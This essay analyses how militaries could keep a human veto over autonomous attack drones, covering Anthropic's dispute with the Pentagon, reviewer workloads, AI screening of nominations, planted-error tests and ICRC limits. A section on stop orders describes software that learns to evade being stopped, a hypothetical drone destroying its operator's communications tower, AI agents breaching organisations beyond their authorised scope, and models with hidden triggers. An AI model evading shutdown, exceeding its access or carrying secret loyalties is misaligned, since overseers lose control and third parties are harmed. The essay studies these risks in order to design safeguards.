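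On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case against the Department of War (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

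Anthropic had much less of a veto than Hegseth suggested. The California court found that the restrictions existed only in contracts. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so it could not have stopped a strike. But Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. If exceptions worked that way, a company executive might have had to approve or refuse part of a particular operation. The Pentagon's objection to that was reasonable, even if the two restrictions themselves were sensible.

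The refusal also had limited effect because Anthropic had competitors. Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. As with General Xu, the person in charge could look for someone more willing. A supplier's refusal is likely to matter more if its product is much better than its rivals'. Even after the ban, government agencies discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence.

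The appeals court's reasoning could discourage other suppliers from refusing. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The Pentagon might use the same reasoning to exclude a company that trained its weapons to decline unlawful attacks. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection would also become a supply-chain risk. The firm expects the decision to allow more aggressive action against contractors the government dislikes.

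### Will the machine obey a stop order?

A veto also requires the machine to stop when a person tells it to. When today's simpler weapons fail to stop, the cause is usually a broken link or a fault. More capable software might learn to avoid being stopped if developers train it by rewarding completed missions, because each stop order would deprive it of a reward. It might, for example, fly behind hills where the signal is weak. Developers could penalise such behaviour, but only if they noticed it.

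In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that destroyed a communications tower so that its operator could not call off its attacks. He later said that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

General-purpose AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. None of these systems were weapons, and the incidents do not show how often a drone would ignore a stop order.

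A drone that could refuse some orders, such as an order to attack a crowd, could still stop whenever its supervisor told it to. But if it took stop orders only from the head of state, the supervisor would have no veto, however obedient the drone was. Testers therefore need to check whose stop orders a weapon obeys. Secret loyalties would make this harder, because a drone could obey its supervisor in every test and ignore her during a coup. Researchers have built language models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears, though only as demonstrations.

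## Which arrangements could keep a veto workable?

No arrangement lets one reviewer check every strike by 200 drones. A force can keep its veto by striking less often or employing more reviewers. It can also check only some strikes, or restrict the drones before launch, but then some mistaken strikes will go ahead unreviewed.

We can compare these options using the earlier example, in which 200 drones nominate 20 targets a minute, one of them by mistake, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each. Suppose also that she stops three-quarters of the mistaken strikes she reviews and approves all the correct ones, and that the force launches a replacement for each drone that destroys itself. All these assumptions are illustrative.

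### Holding fire by default

Under consent control, a drone strikes only after a person approves. Holding fire by default extends this rule to every kind of failure, so the drone also does not strike if the reviewer is busy, her screen freezes or jamming cuts its link.

The ICRC points out that a 1907 treaty already required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

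The cost is lost targets. No reviewer can work every second of a shift, so suppose she is busy 80% of the time. She can then judge 1.6 nominations a minute:

2 × 0.8 = 1.6

The other 18.4 nominations lapse. A drone could circle and nominate the same target again later, which would help with a parked truck but not one driving away. An enemy could also protect its vehicles by jamming the drones.

Blocking every strike that a reviewer hasn't approved fails as a safeguard if she approves them out of habit. A commander who wanted all 20 strikes could press her to spend only three seconds on each, which would leave her little chance to judge whether to approve it.

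Experiments give only modest support for this default, since the small study by Mitchell and colleagues did not clearly show that it prevents wrong strikes.

### A cap on drones per reviewer

A force could instead limit how many drones are active for each reviewer. Each drone nominates a target every ten minutes, or 0.1 a minute, so a reviewer who can judge 1.6 a minute can support 16 drones:

1.6 / 0.1 = 16

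With one reviewer, the force would have to keep 184 of its 200 drones on the ground. It would need 13 reviewers to fly them all.

The reviewers should share one queue. By the queueing formula used earlier, a lone reviewer with 16 drones would start on each nomination after an average of two minutes, and 45% of nominations would still be unjudged two minutes after arriving. If 13 reviewers shared 200 drones, they would start on each nomination after about three seconds on average, and only 2% would be unjudged after two minutes. A platoon that sends out one reviewer with her own 16 drones might therefore comply with the cap and still have a poor veto.

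A force that bought drones to reduce staffing could keep 13 reviewers and still need far fewer people. Flying 200 FPV drones at once today would take 200 pilots, as well as navigators and technicians. Replacing the pilots with 13 reviewers would free 187 people, and removing the reviewers too would free only 13 more.

A cap on the number of drones can fail even if everyone obeys it. If 16 drones reach a busy supply road and each nominates a target every five minutes, the reviewer gets 3.2 nominations a minute and can judge only half of them. A cap on nominations would work better. When the queue grew too long, the software could make some drones wait before nominating another target, though they might lose targets while they waited.

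The evidence also favours capping nominations, because participants in the study by Mitchell and colleagues made more wrong strikes in the busy session, although they had no more drones. But the study was too small to establish whether 16 is the right number.

### Software that picks the doubtful cases

Software could check every nomination and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose the screen picks out 1.6 of the 20 nominations each minute, including 80% of the mistaken ones. One reviewer can judge them all, and she stops three-quarters of the mistakes. The wrong strikes that still go ahead each minute are:

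- *Missed by the screen:* 1 × 20% = 0.2
- *Missed by the reviewer:* 0.8 × 25% = 0.2

That makes 0.4 wrong strikes a minute, or 24 an hour, compared with 60 an hour without review. If the same reviewer instead picked 1.6 nominations a minute at random, 56 wrong strikes an hour would go ahead.

| Arrangement for 200 drones | Correct strikes per hour | Wrong strikes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Veto control, one reviewer choosing at random | 1,140 | 56 |
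| Holding fire by default, one reviewer | 91 | 1 |
| Holding fire by default, 13 reviewers | 1,140 | 15 |
| AI screening, one reviewer | 1,140 | 24 |

The figures for correct strikes in the last two rows are upper limits, because some targets will escape while the drone waits for a reviewer. With a single reviewer, a doubtful nomination would wait an average of about two and a half minutes for an answer. The drone must hold fire during that time, or many of the mistaken strikes the screen had caught would go ahead anyway.

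Screening keeps nearly all the correct strikes and needs only one reviewer, but it allows nine more wrong strikes an hour than 13 reviewers would. It also leaves 92% of the nominations without human review, and even a perfect reviewer could not prevent the 12 wrong strikes an hour among them.

The result depends on the screen making different mistakes from the software that nominates the targets. Grosvenor and colleagues explain why a simple screen that refers only the nominations in which the targeting software has low confidence is risky. A model can be confidently wrong in conditions it wasn't trained on, and its confidence score has the same blind spots. Their example is a vision system trained on summer pictures that behaves differently when the leaves change colour.

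If the screen caught only 20% of the mistakes, 51 wrong strikes an hour would go ahead, not many fewer than with no review. A separate model trained on different data, or a second kind of sensor, should do better, though an enemy would still look for disguises that fooled both.

Medicine offers some evidence that screening can work. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading* (Lång et al., 2023) reports a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, in which software helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The reading workload fell by 44%, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers as with standard double reading. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and no enemy was trying to deceive the software.

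### Testing reviewers with planted errors

All these calculations assume that the reviewer stops three-quarters of the mistakes she sees. A force could measure the real figure by adding false nominations to her queue, such as a picture of a school bus labelled as a troop carrier. If she approved one, the software would block the order and notify her that it had been a test.

Airports use this method. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether she missed a planted item.

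The tests matter because people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A reviewer who sees one mistake in 20 nominations may have the same problem, and better targeting software would make it worse by making mistakes rarer. AI screening might help, because half of the nominations that reached the reviewer in the example would be mistakes.

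A few tests are not enough to judge one person. If she stops 15 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. If she stops 75 of 100, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%. If one nomination in 20 were a test, she would see about five tests an hour, so 100 of them would take around 21 hours. The tests would also take up 5% of her time, which would lower her cap from 16 drones to 15.

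Reviewers might learn to recognise the tests, especially if the planted pictures were sharper than real ones. They might also approve a real nomination carelessly, assuming the software would block it if it were wrong. The tests can contain only mistakes that somebody has thought of, so nobody would have planted the school in Minab as an error while the database still listed it as a military site.

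The force would also have to count how many genuine targets she refused, or someone who refused everything would get a perfect score. The *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) of the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) says that states should reduce automation bias as much as possible. It does not propose planted errors or any other test of whether they have succeeded.

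### Stopping a group or a whole mission

A supervisor who cannot judge each strike might still be able to recall a group of drones. Suppose she divides the 200 drones into ten groups of 20. Each group nominates 20 targets in ten minutes, and on average one is a mistake. If she recalls a group for ten minutes after seeing one mistake, she can expect to prevent one wrong strike and 19 correct ones.

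That is a poor trade if the mistakes are unrelated, but a much better one if they have a common cause, such as a ceasefire, a crowd of refugees on the road or a software fault. If a fault made half the group's nominations wrong, the same recall would prevent ten wrong strikes and ten correct ones. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern with digital controls is a fault that every copy of the software shares. Drones running the same software could share a fault too, so one strange nomination may be a good reason to look at the whole group.

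Recalling a smaller group means giving up fewer strikes. With 40 groups of five, recalling one for ten minutes would forgo about five strikes, but the supervisor would have four times as many groups to watch.

She may also fail to notice that a recall is needed. In his paper on disaster response, Longo notes that swarm operators see information that software has already filtered, combined and ranked. A display showing "Group 4: 20 vehicles found" would not show that one of them is the bus. He also warns that the operator nearest the system tends to get the blame. A supervisor might be held responsible for a wrong strike that she could have stopped only by giving up 19 correct ones.

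The exercise at Fort Campbell showed that one person can give orders to groups of robots, but it did not test whether that person would notice a mistake in time and recall the right group.

### Limits set before launch

Advance limits can constrain a drone even after everyone has lost contact with it, and they do not require it to stop attacking. The ICRC has proposed such limits since 2021. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For all others, it wants states to:

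- restrict targets to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships;
- limit the duration and area of the operation;
- limit the scale of use, including the number of strikes;
- use the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- ensure, as far as feasible, that a person can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it.

If supervision and timely deactivation are not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

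In its 2021 position, the ICRC cited limiting targets to military objectives by nature as an example of a possible restriction. It now treats this restriction as essential.

The argument for the limits is that a commander can judge every possible strike in advance only if there are few of them, and each limit rules some out.

The limit on targets excludes those whose legal status is most likely to change. A tank is almost always a military object, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does so, and may be full of civilians an hour later. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to strike utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying civilians to safety.

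This limit would seriously handicap the force in our example. An ammunition truck of a civilian model is a military objective because of its use, not its nature. Drones could still hunt tanks by themselves, but a person would have to pick out each such truck. In Ukraine, where both armies attack supply vehicles far behind the front, many genuine targets could escape attack as a result.

A limit on the number of strikes also caps the damage from mistakes. Without a reviewer, the 200 drones would make about 60 wrong strikes in an hour. If their commander allowed only 100 strikes in total, about five would be wrong, even if jamming stopped anyone from calling the drones off.

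Separate software could enforce some of these limits. Grosvenor and colleagues built a system for engineering and other demanding work in which a learned model can propose an action, but fixed rules can block it. On a drone, such rules could check its position, the time and the number of strikes so far. They could not reliably check whether civilians were present, because that would depend on the drone recognising them. An area limit alone does little to protect the people inside the area.

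The experts' December 2025 draft contained similar limits on target types, duration, area and number of strikes. It also said a weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission without human intervention. But it called for timely deactivation "and/or" a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself, so a timer might have met this requirement.

By the summer of 2026, the draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked for that restriction to be restored in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and proposed a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The states that later agreed to two more years of talks have not committed to either proposal.

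Treaties on older weapons show that such limits are possible, but not that they are always enough. The 2008 convention banning cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition can detect a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself, among other conditions. In 1996, states agreed to landmine rules that required fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed active. Most states soon decided that these rules did not protect people well enough, and banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

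### Does a decision made before launch still count?

A commander who can keep her drones on the ground has a veto over the mission. People disagree about whether her decision to launch still amounts to human control if circumstances change after the drones have left.

The ICRC argues that instructions given in advance are not a sufficient precaution. Because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch, someone should be able to watch the situation and intervene. It adds that a weapon's speed does not excuse the attacker from this duty. If a slower weapon would achieve the same aim and leave time to protect civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it.

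Turkey disagrees about how much control the law requires. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to human judgement and control in the experts' final report create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. That reading is reasonable where constant control is impossible, but it does not settle what a commander should do when she could have kept a link to the weapon and chose not to.

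How long her decision remains sound depends on how quickly the scene changes. Suppose she checks a road and finds no civilian vehicles on it, and that one enters the area every half hour on average, at random times. The chance that at least one has entered after *t* hours is:

1 − e^(−2*t*)

The chance is 3% after one minute, 28% after ten minutes and 86% after an hour. If the area were twice as large and had twice as much traffic, the chance after ten minutes would be 49%. Her decision is a good guide for a shell that lands within a minute, but a poor one for a drone that searches for an hour.

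The operators of the drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 could have refused to launch them, but they could not revise that decision after launch because the drones had no antennas for reaching an operator. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the petrol station was 14 kilometres from the front line, which is more than eight minutes' flight at 100 kilometres an hour. Nobody could have called the drones off during that time, even after learning more about the people nearby.

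A commander can extend her judgement a little by giving conditional orders, such as telling a drone to break off its attack if it sees a bus. This works only for things she has anticipated and the drone can recognise. If an ambulance arrives instead, nobody has decided what the drone should do.

A commander who decides before launch can therefore veto the launch, but that veto covers the strike only while someone can still reverse the decision. After that, the commander is relying on a forecast. The forecast may be good enough to make the attack lawful, but governments should not describe it as the power to stop a strike.

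### Would a force with these limits lose?

The main military objection is that an enemy might not accept the same limits. In the example, a force with one reviewer that holds fire by default makes 91 correct strikes an hour, while an enemy with the same drones and no reviewer makes 1,140. A commander could reasonably think that a difference of more than twelve to one would decide a battle.

The ICRC acknowledges that a version of this problem has slowed the elimination of anti-personnel mines, because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. In public, however, Russia, the United States and other opponents of new binding rules argue that existing law is enough, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

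The objection is strongest for defence against missiles. A missile that flies at 900 kilometres an hour and appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds. If ten arrive together, one reviewer needs five minutes to judge them at 30 seconds each. A ship that held fire until the reviewer finished would probably sink.

But the ICRC's limits can allow this kind of defence. Missiles are military objectives by nature, and there may be no civilians nearby on the open sea. The ICRC mentions defensive weapons that fire automatically while a person supervises and can intervene. A navy could accept all these limits and still defend the ship this way, provided the crew kept automatic fire away from airliners and fishing boats.

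The objection is weakest for attacks on people among civilians. A weapon may not be able to tell whether a man is raising his hands to surrender or lifting a rifle. A wounded soldier can become protected from attack within seconds. A commander who waits for a person to judge usually risks losing one fighter for a few minutes, rather than a ship and its crew. An enemy that skips this check gains little military advantage and kills more civilians.

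The harder cases lie between these two. Suppose infantry are crossing a field with no civilians in it towards a thinly held trench, and jamming has cut every radio link. The defenders may die if their drones don't fire. The ICRC would still ban drones that hunt the attackers by themselves, because some of the attackers may be wounded or trying to surrender. A force that obeyed this ban could lose the trench to one that did not.

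Terminal guidance reduces that disadvantage when a pilot can choose the target before the link fails. Hindustan Times reports that Ukraine's defence ministry claimed a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes between the start of 2026 and September. In the ministry's tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without further help from the pilot. The ministry said a person still decided when to use the technology. Fibre-optic cable can also help over short distances.

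Thirteen reviewers would also remove most of the twelvefold gap in the example. The force would still have trouble if it could not train enough reviewers, or if jamming cut the link before anyone could choose a target.

Limits put a force at less of a disadvantage if its enemies accept them too, and the ICRC argues that agreement is easiest before anyone has fielded the weapon. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, so no army had to give up a weapon it already relied on. Autonomous drones that attack people may soon be past that stage, if the reports from Bakhmut and of Russia's V2U are accurate.
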